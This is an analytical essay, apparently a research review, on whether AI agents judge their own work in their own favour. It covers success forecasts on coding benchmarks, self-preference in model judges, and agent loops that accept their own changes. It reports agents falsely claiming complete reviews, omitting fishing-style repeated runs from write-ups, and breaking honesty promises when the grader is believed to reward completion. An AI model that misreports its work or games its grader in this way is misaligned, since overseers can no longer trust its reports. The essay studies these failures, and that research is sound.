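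There is good evidence that people judge in their own favour when the facts are ambiguous, but they found it hard to dismiss a quiz result. A model that reasons exactly as people do might therefore give both sides the same forecast if a contract plainly says that late delivery cancels the debt.

A model usually reads documents with its role already given, because developers tend to put the role in the instructions, ahead of any documents. Most language models process text from left to right, so their internal representation of a word can depend on earlier words but not on later ones. If the case file comes first and the role second, the model processes the file identically for both sides. But it can still refer back to the file while writing its answer, after it has been given the role. Giving the role last may therefore protect a model from bias less than it protects a person who has already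 written down a neutral estimate.

A language model could acquire the bias just by imitating human text. It learns to predict the next words, and a plaintiff's lawyer probably tends to write that the claim is worth a lot. A model writing as that lawyer might name a high figure without weighing the evidence selectively. Lawyers' letters also contain plenty of bluffing, so the model could repeat a bargaining position as private advice to its own client. But judges' opinions and books on negotiation are human text too, and a model could just as well imitate a careful adviser. Learning from human text therefore makes a biased forecast possible but gives little reason to think it likely.

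Training a model to serve users does not clearly bias it towards the side it is assigned. If the people who rate its answers prefer agreeable ones, the model may learn to tell users that they have a strong case. This user-serving bias would favour whoever is asking. Suppose that a mediator asks the supplier's agent what the unpaid invoice is worth. Role bias would tilt the answer towards the supplier, but user-serving bias would not. Training may also reward a model for admitting mistakes and adding warnings, which could make it too critical of its own work or too pessimistic about its client's chances.

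The most obvious objection is that a model has no stake, since nobody pays it if the supplier wins. *Blind Spots* (Konow, 2005) reviews an experiment in which people divided $5 between themselves and a stranger. They said they would keep 61.7% when the money was imaginary, but kept 77.8% when it was real, so the excess over an equal split was less than half as large without a stake. However, the experiment measured what people took, not what they thought was fair. Spamann's law students are a better comparison because they made predictions, which shifted even though the students had little to gain. The lack of a stake is therefore a strong objection to applying Konow's theory of a troubled conscience to a model, but a much weaker objection to applying selective weighing.

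Training could also produce self-serving bias in a model that has no personal stake in the outcome, such as a desire for money. Suppose developers reward a model for winning negotiations, and versions with inflated forecasts win more often because they hold out longer. Training would then favour inflated forecasts.

So the conclusion is a reasonable hypothesis, but the premises don't establish it. A model could also show the human pattern for a different reason, which would affect the choice of remedy. Asking a model for the weaknesses in its case might correct a one-sided search for arguments, but might do nothing if the model is imitating a confident lawyer. A model that shows no gap may have two biases that cancel out.

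### What "self" could mean for a model

For a person, the self that a bias favours is usually obvious. In a debate, for example, the same person prepares the speech, gives it and gets the score. For a language model, at least five things could count as that self.

| What the model might favour | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Its weights, the trained numbers that all copies of the model share | Unlabelled work of equal quality from the same model and from another model |
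| This conversation | The same work, labelled as the model's own, in the original conversation and in a new one |
| The work just produced | The same work, presented as the model's or as the user's |
| The assigned side | The same case file, with the opposite role |
| The principal | The same assigned side, argued for the supplier or for a neutral mediator |

One of these candidates can easily be present without the others. In the story of the faulty authentication patch, the reviewer had the same weights as the agent that wrote the patch but worked in a separate conversation. If it favoured the patch, it might have been responding to something familiar in the code, but it had no earlier statements of its own to defend. When two copies of one model negotiate against each other, a preference for their shared weights gives neither a reason to favour its client, but a preference for the assigned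 side would still make their forecasts diverge.

The last two rows are the hardest to separate, because an agent normally argues for its principal. A mediator could separate them by asking an agent to prepare the supplier's case for the mediator's use only. If the agent's private forecast still leaned towards the supplier, being assigned a side would be enough to produce the bias.

### What each explanation predicts

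If selective weighing is the cause, the gap between roles should be larger when the case file is ambiguous and smaller when one document settles the matter. The model should also produce more arguments for its own side, and balancing the arguments should bring the forecasts closer together. Raising the invoice from $60,000 to $6 million without changing the evidence should barely change the gap as a share of the claim.

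The stake matters much more under Konow's explanation. The gap should grow when the model or its principal supposedly has more to gain, and when there is a convenient excuse, such as an arbitrary difference in pay rates. Fairness judgments should also shift more when the model has to justify taking a large share than when it is instructed that fairness is irrelevant.

If models persuade themselves in order to persuade others, a model that expects to argue with the customer's agent should give its own principal a higher forecast than one that only has to make a private estimate. Its inflated forecasts should also make its messages more convincing. If they don't, self-persuasion would not be a strategy, though it could still be a by-product of producing arguments.

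Melnikoff and Strohminger's results suggest another comparison, between a model that expects to represent the supplier and one that has read the same instructions but will never act on them. If advocacy itself matters, only the first model's forecast should shift, even with no money at stake and nobody to persuade. Such a shift would be compatible with selective weighing, since preparing to argue a side may cause it.

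If the bias comes from imitation, it should depend on wording. Calling the model "the supplier's lawyer" should raise its forecast more than calling it "an analyst working for the supplier", even if both descriptions come with the same duties. If the bias comes from agreeableness, the forecast should favour whoever is asking.

Finished code has no opposing side, but some of the same predictions apply. If a model weighs evidence selectively, it should find more reasons why a patch works when reviewing it as its own than when reviewing the same patch as a stranger's. The difference should be greatest where the tests leave room for doubt. If the model is merely agreeable, its rating should depend more on whether the user seems to want the patch to work than on whose patch it is.

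## How well agents estimate whether they succeeded

A coding agent can estimate its chance of success before it starts, while it works or after it finishes. In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues compared estimates from all three stages on 100 tasks randomly chosen from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult problems from real software projects. The average task required changing 107 lines of code in about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted every task.

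For each attempt, a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Agents estimating beforehand saw only the task and the existing code, those estimating midway saw the work so far, and those estimating afterwards saw the finished patch. None could run the code, because a test result would have revealed whether the attempt succeeded.

| Model | Before | After 25% of steps | After 50% | After 75% | Finished patch | Actual success rate |
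|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

All three models overestimated how likely finished patches were to succeed, by 38, 55 and 34 percentage points. Most of the large errors were overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%.

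The estimates also barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. For finished patches, the AUROC was 0.58 for GPT, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

Seeing the patch didn't clearly improve the models' estimates of whether they succeeded, though one would expect it to. AUROC before the work was 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini, slightly higher in each case than after it. These differences could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for GPT ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's intervals were about as wide. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three models did better beforehand, but if seeing the patch made no difference, that would still happen about one time in eight.

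One of the tasks was to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. The agent that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, that the patch's author would not know the exact name of a setting in the underlying browser engine. The agent that saw the patch estimated 82% and said the "logic seems sound", but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code distracts a reviewer from what makes the task hard.

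The estimates fell as the work went on in 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's, a pattern the paper calls "cold feet". They fell about as much when the attempt succeeded as when it failed, so the drop would not help an engineer decide which attempts to stop early. Claude's estimates fell slightly more in successful attempts (46 points against 38). Halfway through, Claude was better calibrated on average, with a mean estimate of 37% that was fairly close to its actual success rate. But its AUROC was only 0.52, which means its estimates barely distinguished the attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work, but that figure is very uncertain because only 22 of its attempts succeeded.

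Consulting several models would not have solved the problem. Before the work began, all three models agreed on 87% of the tasks about whether the attempt would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

### Whose patches the reviewers preferred

These inflated estimates may not show that models favour their own work. Forecasts made before the work were about as inflated as the later reviews (and Gemini's were more inflated), although there was no patch yet to be lenient about. The agents that reviewed finished patches had not written them either, though they had the same weights as the agents that had.

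A model might still prefer code from its own weights because the code looks familiar. Kaddour and colleagues checked this in a much smaller comparison, with a sample of 25, by having GPT and Gemini each review both models' patches.

| Reviewer | Average estimate for GPT's patches | Average estimate for Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini | 91% | 72% |

GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. GPT's patches also succeeded more often in the main experiment, so the ratings may reflect the quality of the patches rather than bias for or against the reviewer's own work.

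A rough calculation separates the two explanations. Suppose both reviewers see the same advantage *q* in GPT's patches, and each adds the same bonus *s* to its own work. GPT's preference for its own patches is then *q* + *s* = 23, and Gemini's preference for GPT's patches is *q* − *s* = 19. This gives *q* = 21 and *s* = 2. A two-point bonus means very little with a sample of 25. Because it assumes equal bonuses, the calculation can't detect a case in which GPT favours itself and Gemini is too hard on itself. A test of self-attribution bias could rule out this possibility.

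Favouritism toward their own work can't explain most of the agents' overconfidence. Gemini estimated that 91% of a rival model's patches would work, a higher estimate than either model gave for its own patches.

### Estimates from the agent doing the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked the model doing the task, rather than an observer, to estimate its chance of success. In one experiment, published in December 2025, ten OpenAI and Anthropic models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of real programming problems. They could make up to 70 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command. After each call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its answer.

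All ten models were overconfident. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of them, became substantially less overconfident as it worked, and every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before answering were no better at estimating their success than those that didn't.

The Sonnet models' estimates best separated successes from failures early in the work, when their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail. Later, their confidence in the failing attempts caught up, and the AUROC fell below its starting value. Several of these models recovered much of the loss when they reflected on the answer they had submitted. For four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, the final estimate separated successes from failures significantly better than the first.

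Finishing a task can improve a model's estimate of success, at least when the model can see the whole history of the work. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment saw only the patch. Midway through the work, confidence fell in the experiment where a separate agent watched and rose in the one where a Sonnet model was doing the work. This difference fits the idea that agents defend work in their own conversation, but it is only weak evidence because the experiments used different tasks, models and prompts.

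Barkan and colleagues also asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before writing any code. They turned off the models' hidden reasoning so that the models couldn't solve a task before making the forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easy tasks from hard ones better than chance. Among Claude models, overconfidence decreased steadily as general ability increased. GPT models and Meta's Llama models showed no such trend.

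These experiments had no human participants, so they can't show whether the weakness is peculiar to machines. Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Cash and others that compared language models with people on trivia and on interpreting hand-drawn pictures. The models separated their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better. Nobody has made the same comparison on these long coding tasks, partly because having people attempt them would be expensive.

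### Newer models

The models in these experiments came out in 2025 or earlier. *Blind Spots: Where Small Language Models Fall Behind Frontier Models on Terminal Tasks* (October 2026) found much the same when it asked models to forecast their success on two sets of command-line tasks before acting. All of the models overestimated their success on both sets. On the easier set, the smallest overestimate was 13 percentage points, for GLM-5.2, and the largest was 38, for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set, the overestimates were 15 and 41 points. The models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but not quite enough.

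Agents can also underestimate themselves. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (October 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 how long they would need for a task, and the forecasts were mostly too long. People usually make the opposite mistake, known as the planning fallacy. If the agents had simply learned to flatter themselves, we would expect them to promise quick work as well. Perhaps they learned how long such tasks take from text about human programmers, who are slower.

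### Loops in which an agent judges its own progress

A wrong estimate does more damage when the agent acts on it without asking anyone. Some agents now work in long loops, making a change, deciding whether it helped and then building on it. If an agent accepts a harmful change, every later change starts from a worse position.

In July 2026, Park and Choi tested this in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* with an agent that edited a website to get more people to sign up. After each change, a simulator that the agent could not access counted how many of a fixed group of imaginary visitors would sign up. Each run lasted six cycles. In some runs the agent's own claim of improvement was enough to keep a change, in others a stronger model had to approve it, and in the rest the simulator decided.

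Across these runs, the agent made 54 changes and claimed that each one would increase sign-ups. In 56% of the cycles, sign-ups stayed the same or fell. Since the claim never varied, it carried no information about which changes had worked.

In one run, the agent raised a site's sign-ups from 33 to 104 with three changes that removed unnecessary steps and made the invitation to join clearer. It then added a line about other satisfied users, an email box and a named testimonial, all standard advice for such pages. Sign-ups fell after each addition, ending at 91. Across the three runs in which the agent's own assessment was enough, the final site was on average 19% worse than the best version the agent had reached.

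The stronger model also made many mistakes, although it hadn't written the changes, saw the full text of each one and was told to be critical. It accepted 4 of the 10 changes that did not help and rejected 3 of the 8 that did. When Park and Choi changed the task so that success meant meeting five written requirements, such as having a form and between 40 and 80 words of text, the same model made no mistakes. Its earlier errors therefore came mainly from being unable to see what the simulated visitors would do. The agent faced the same difficulty, so having written the changes may not explain its errors.

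The agent's own claims did not improve in the same way. Even when it could see the five requirements, half of the changes it proposed achieved nothing, and it kept editing the wording after it had met all five. This looks more like self-serving bias, but the experiment is a poor test of it because the agent had to produce a change in every cycle. The rule for accepting its claims required only an edit and a reason for it. Nobody asked the agent how likely the change was to help, or let it say that the previous version was better.

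These results come from one agent model and three runs of each kind. The simulator's criteria are also somewhat arbitrary. It counted the agent's decision to stop verifying email addresses as an improvement, though that might harm a real business. The experiment is good evidence that an agent's claim of progress shouldn't decide whether a loop continues and that external checks may be necessary, but it is weak evidence about why the claims were wrong.

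### Telling misjudgment from overstatement

An agent that reports success on a failed task may have overestimated its work, or it may have had good reason to doubt the work and reported success anyway. Better evidence or a closer look at the patch might correct a misjudgment, but if the agent overstates what it has found, a better estimate may not make its report more accurate.

Most studies of false reports don't separate self-serving bias from honest error. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims of completion with the actual state of the system. One of its test suites, AppWorld, gives agents everyday tasks in simulated phone apps. Among agents that explicitly announce when they are done, 75.8% of failures on AppWorld came with a claim of success, and the share ranged from 13% to 89% across models. Easier tasks had more such failures, because agents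 looked around briefly and then declared the job finished. That could be carelessness rather than bias, since an agent that never checked may have had no reason to think it had failed.

In other cases, the agent may not know what success requires. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors firmly rejected both results. One recurring problem was poor judgment about what makes research good enough to publish. An agent with that problem could submit a weak paper and sincerely believe it was finished.

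### Decisions that follow the estimate

Researchers can test whether an agent's estimate is sincere by checking whether it acts on the estimate when mistakes are penalized. Barkan and colleagues offered models imaginary contracts for programming tasks. A model that accepted a contract would earn $1 if it succeeded and lose $1 if it failed. A model with probability *p* of success can expect to earn *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 dollars, so the contract is worth taking only if *p* is above 50%.

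The models' stated estimates strongly predicted which contracts they took, and their decisions were roughly what a sensible but cautious person would choose if the estimates were right. But the estimates were too high. The researchers had chosen the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that put its chances at 70% on every contract would expect to earn 40 cents from each, but would earn nothing on average by accepting them all. If the models had privately held lower estimates than they stated, they should have turned down more of these contracts.

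This is reasonable evidence that the overconfidence is sincere, in the limited sense that the model acts on the estimate it states. But the model gave its estimate and its decision for the same contract, and may have accepted because it had just written a high number. Asking for them in separate conversations would help rule this out. The money was also imaginary. Nobody rewarded the model for sounding confident in this setting, so a model that is sincere about a contract could still oversell its work to a user.

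### Reports that contradict the agent's own record

An agent can be honestly mistaken about whether its work will pass hidden tests, but a false statement about what it did a few minutes ago is harder to explain. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., September 2026) tested twelve models on statements about their own recent actions. Agents had to review a set of files, such as the code of a payments service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and report how they had done it. The researchers checked each agent's action log to see which files it had opened. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file.

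Even by this generous standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. They claimed to have reviewed everything in 409 of these runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in only 152. Claude Opus 5 did best, but 59% of its incomplete reviews were still misleading, compared with 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Someone who trusted the false claim would have had no reason to look for the missed defects.

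Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material falsely claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read almost all of it. An agent could make such a claim by mistake, because it lost track of a long list of files or repeated what a helper agent told it. But if mistakes like these explained all the false claims, we would expect most of them to come from agents that had missed only a file or two. The finding makes simple miscounting a less likely explanation, but it doesn't prove an intention to mislead. Smyth and colleagues deliberately defined overclaiming so that they wouldn't have to infer intent.

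They suggest two ways in which training might produce the behaviour. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader (often an automated program) scores the agent's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader can't distinguish real work from a convincing summary, claiming to have finished scores as well as finishing and takes less effort. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported. Training would then never have penalised a habit of reporting completion whether or not the work was done, and the habit would show only when the work became tedious. Neither explanation requires the model to have an accurate estimate of its success and hide it.

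Evidence that an agent knew better must come from elsewhere, such as its written reasoning. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an experiment of this kind by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips and asked them to invent a better way of training a language model. It compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for speed, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

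Both models reported more than this. When their methods failed to help, they repeated nearly identical training runs. Results vary by chance from run to run, so the best result from enough runs of a useless method will look like progress. The transcripts show that both models repeated the runs despite recognising this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

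The overstatement here is probably not just a misjudgment, because the reasoning contains the fact that the report omits or plays down. Owen and Bye are more cautious and say it could reflect intentional cheating, real confusion or incoherent behaviour. An agent can record a correct observation on the first day and fail to use it when writing its summary on the last. The transcripts contain no estimate of how good the method was, so we can't tell how much the reports overstated it. The evidence also comes from a single task with two models.

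### What training rewards

If a model adjusts its reports to please a grader, those reports should change when its beliefs about the grader change. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested something close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

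The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

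The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents it had read described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Because the two copies differed only in what they had read about the grader and the leaders, this is strong evidence that the model's honesty had come to depend on what it expected the grader to reward.

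Højmark and colleagues didn't measure success estimates, so their results are much weaker evidence about those. A model that breaks a promise to satisfy a grader might also report a 90% chance of success when it has reason to expect 40%. But rewarding confident reports could also raise the estimate itself, in which case the report would be sincere. To distinguish these cases, researchers could adapt the method by teaching one copy of a model that the grader rewards high estimates and another that it rewards accurate ones, then offering both copies the contracts from Barkan and colleagues' experiment. If the copies stated different estimates but chose the same contracts, the first would be overstating its chances. If they also chose different contracts, the estimate the model acts on would probably have changed too. The released o3 had further training, so it may behave differently from the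 versions Højmark and colleagues studied.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that had rewarded attempts that only looked successful. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the user in 94% of their incomplete reviews. They may have learned to admit that a task is impossible, but not that they skipped part of a task they could have done.

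In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a different approach: training a model to confess. After its usual answer, the model writes a second text about where it fell short of its instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a shortcut. The researchers found that GPT-5 Thinking often confessed to faults it had concealed in its first answer.

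Such a confession shows that the model could identify the fault when asked, but it may have missed the fault while writing the first answer and noticed it only because the request prompted a fresh look. A confession that reports no fault is even harder to interpret, because the model may have done nothing wrong or may have sincerely overrated its work. Training the model to be honest would not correct sincere overrating.

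### Looking inside the model

All of these methods rely on what a model writes or does. Another method uses its internal activations, the numbers it computes while it works. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (September 2026), Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla recorded the activations of three small coding models at the points where an agent chose its next action. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict from these activations whether the agent would succeed.

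The probe did better than predictions based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. For the largest of the three models, the AUROC on command-line tasks was 0.81 with the probe and 0.63 without it. Either this probe or a related method that tracks changes in the activations gave the best result in each of the nine combinations of model and task.

So these models carried information about their chances of success that their word probabilities didn't reveal, but that doesn't show that they had a hidden estimate. The researchers trained the probe on past successes and failures, and it may have learned to recognise signs of a difficult task that the model itself never uses when asked how it is doing. Mammen and colleagues also didn't ask the models to estimate their chances, so the probe's predictions can't be compared with stated estimates. A more informative experiment would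 collect both for the same tasks, once when the model expects a grader to reward confidence and once when it doesn't. If the stated estimate rose when the model expected that reward but the probe's prediction didn't change, overstatement would become much more plausible than misjudgment.

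## Whether models judge the same work more kindly when it is their own

When GPT and Gemini reviewed each other's patches, both preferred GPT's, so any bias towards a reviewer's own work could only be small. But the patches differed in quality, so the comparison gives only a rough estimate of that bias. A better test attributes the same patch to one author in some reviews and to another author in others.

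Suppose that a reviewer's rating of a patch is the sum of its quality *q*, its fit with the reviewer's taste *t*, and a bonus *a* if the patch is the reviewer's own. Self-preference, which is favouring one's own output over another's, then mixes all three:

$$\text{self-preference} = (q_{\text{own}} - q_{\text{rival}}) + (t_{\text{own}} - t_{\text{rival}}) + a$$

A model that writes long comments in its code may also like long comments when it reviews code, whoever wrote them. A test of self-attribution bias therefore shows the reviewer the same patch, presented once as its own work and once as someone else's. The patch's quality and the reviewer's taste are the same in both cases, so the difference in ratings measures the effect of attribution. But changing the apparent author often means moving the patch to a different place in the conversation, which may also affect the rating.

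### Recognition or familiarity

Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng studied self-preference in 2024 using summaries of news articles. They found that GPT-4 could recognise its own text, and that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. In the same year, Koki Wataoka and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, that judges prefer text with low perplexity, meaning text that is easy for them to predict. A model's own text is usually easy for it to predict, so the model would score it highly even if it could not recognise the text as its own.

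In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Pombal, Rei and Martins compared outputs of similar perplexity. Judges' unjustified favour towards their own outputs almost disappeared on medical questions, but on programming problems the ratio of favour towards their own outputs to favour towards others was still 1.48, where 1 means no bias. Familiarity therefore does not seem to explain all of the bias. The bias was strongest for outputs that the judge identified as its own. That fits Panickssery's account, but a judge may also be more likely to identify an output as its own because it already rates it highly.

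To remove differences in wording, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each choose 20 elements for a story from the same list of 200 sentences. The models then rated all the selections without knowing who had made them. Their tastes were distinct enough that a simple program could identify the model behind a selection about half of the time, compared with one time in ten by chance. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. No overall self-preference remained once the analysis adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that mostly used just two neighbouring scores, so a familiar pattern of choices was evidently not enough to produce self-preference.

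### Deserved and undeserved preference

A model should prefer its own answers when they are better, so Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths, general knowledge and programming questions with checkable answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. Among maths problems that only one of the two models had solved, Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, was right about 97% of the times it chose its own solution. But when its own solution was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but when they did give one, they were more likely to prefer it to the correct answer.

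This apparent bias may arise because a model that can't solve a problem is also a poor judge of anyone's solution to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. In their version of the maths test, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54%, compared with about 34% for other models' wrong answers. Only the difference of about 20 percentage points can count as favouring itself, and it is based on just 20 problems.

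This correction left only about a tenth of the apparent self-preference across all their experiments. With news summaries like those in Panickssery's study, the result reversed, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to favour their own inferior summaries than another model's. Several of the larger Qwen models still clearly favoured themselves, but the early studies seem to have greatly overstated the bias.

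Many tasks have no checkable answer, so researchers need some other measure of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had people rate 5,364 answers from nine models, and then had the same nine models rate them. Leaving out some terms, they fitted

$$\text{score from judge } j = \alpha_j + \beta_j \times \text{human score} + \gamma_j \times \text{own}$$

where "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 if it didn't. The constant *α_j* allows for a lenient or strict judge, *β_j* for how closely it follows the human scores, and *γ_j* is its self-bias. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave themselves a bonus of about 0.02 on a scale where most averages lay between 0.90 and 1. That is small, but it could decide which of two close rivals comes out ahead. GPT and Claude models also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama 3 8B marked its own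 answers down.

Human scores remove *q* from the comparison but not *t*. If a judge scores its own writing style higher than people do, the regression will count this as self-bias. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, found that style matters a good deal. They compared how often a judge picked its own answers with how often a panel of other models picked them. An early version of Llama-3.1-8B picked its own answers more often than the panel did, by 18.7 percentage points. The gap fell to 7.2 points after another model rewrote all the answers in the same style.

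They also found less bias in larger models. This can be consistent with the result that stronger models favor their own wrong answers more often, because stronger models give fewer wrong answers. A model that gets 10 questions in 100 wrong and favors its own answer on 80% of those makes 8 bad judgments, while one that gets 50 wrong and favors its own answer on half of those makes 25.

### The same patch in three places

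Khullar and colleagues asked for ratings of the same patches in different layouts, to avoid comparing different answers. They used SWE-bench problems that a weaker model had failed to solve. A model wrote one patch for each problem and rated its correctness out of ten, and the project's tests determined whether the patch worked. The table gives the AUROC for GPT-5's ratings of its own patches.

| Layout | Where the patch appears | AUROC |
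|---|---|---|
| Baseline | In the user's message, in a new conversation | 0.99 |
| Previous turn | In the model's earlier answer, after which the user asks for a rating | 0.92 |
| Same turn | In the same answer as the rating | 0.89 |

Given one working and one failing patch, GPT-5 would rank them wrongly about 1 time in 100 in the baseline layout and about 11 times in 100 when it rated the patch in the same answer. The ranking got worse because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones. This may be partly because a working patch already rated 9 has little room for a higher rating.

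A lack of ability is unlikely to explain the result, because GPT-5 could tell the same patches apart almost perfectly when they came from the user. That baseline is surprisingly good. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, reviewers of finished patches scored only 0.51 to 0.58, and they hadn't written the patches in the same conversation either. The fixes for SWE-bench issues are public, so models may have seen some in training. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the layout of the conversation matters than that a reviewer in a new conversation is reliable.

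To check whether the self-attributing layouts alone raised ratings, the researchers put one model's patches into another model's answers. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if it had written them, its AUROC was 0.99 in both layouts. Across other pairs of models too, the inflation was greatest when the model rating the patch had actually written it. A developer who tests a reviewer on a stored collection of other models' patches could therefore miss the bias.

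So the bias in correctness ratings seems to appear only when the model wrote the patch and the conversation also presents it as the model's own. Familiar wording alone can't explain this, because the wording was just as familiar in the baseline. Perhaps when someone else's patch is presented as the model's earlier answer, the model detects that it differs from what it would have written.

Models also rated risky actions as less risky when the conversation presented the actions as their own.

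### Being told who wrote it

Stating who wrote the code made much less difference. Khullar and colleagues told models that a patch was their own, told them that another model had written it, or said nothing about its author. The average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of ten. The models were rating how risky the code was, so this is less direct evidence about how they rate correctness.

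Chae and colleagues found an effect of similar size, but they seem to disagree, mostly about whether to call it small. They labelled selections of story elements as "your own selection" or "another language model". The "own" label raised ratings by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, whoever had really made the selection, and all ten models gave higher ratings under it. The increase is about 7% of the scale's range, compared with 5% for half a point out of ten. A judge may also rely more on a label when it rates a story, which has no correct answer, than when it rates code.

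In another test, with research proposals, labeling a proposal as the model's own raised its overall rating by about 0.2 points out of ten but slightly lowered its feasibility rating. If models simply favored their own work, both ratings should have risen.

### More reasoning

Evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning reduces the bias. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason and found no consistent improvement, though they were again measuring ratings of risk. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that longer reasoning made judges much less likely to choose their own wrong answers. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated this test with their correction, the results were mixed, and Qwen models seemed to favour themselves more when they reasoned first.

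More effort does seem to help reviewers find faults in general. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, asked three Claude 5.5 models to review 90 agent-written patches. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not have required what the failing test checked, so some of these acceptances may have been reasonable. The result doesn't contradict Khullar and colleagues, because the experiment didn't vary the apparent author. Longer reasoning could help a model find more faults in everyone's code and still leave it more lenient towards its own.

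### Errors that models correct only in other people's text

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) moved errors between speakers in much the same way. If a user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, a model will usually correct it. Tsui put the same error into the model's own answer and let the model continue. The blind spot is the share of its corrections that the model loses as a result:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in the model's answer}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's message}}$$

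A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its success rate falls when an error is presented as its own instead of the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error but 28% of the time after its own supposed error has a blind spot of 65%. The average was about 65% for 14 open models that had no special training in long reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41%.

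The two cases differ in more than who made the error. A user who states a wrong sum invites a reply, but nobody asks the model to check a sum in its own answer, so Tsui limits the claim to the speaker's role in the conversation and doesn't extend it to authorship. The models also hadn't made these errors themselves, so the results may be a poor guide to how models treat work they did produce. When Tsui put errors that models had made and left uncorrected into a user's message, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. The models probably couldn't recognise some of the others no matter where they appeared.

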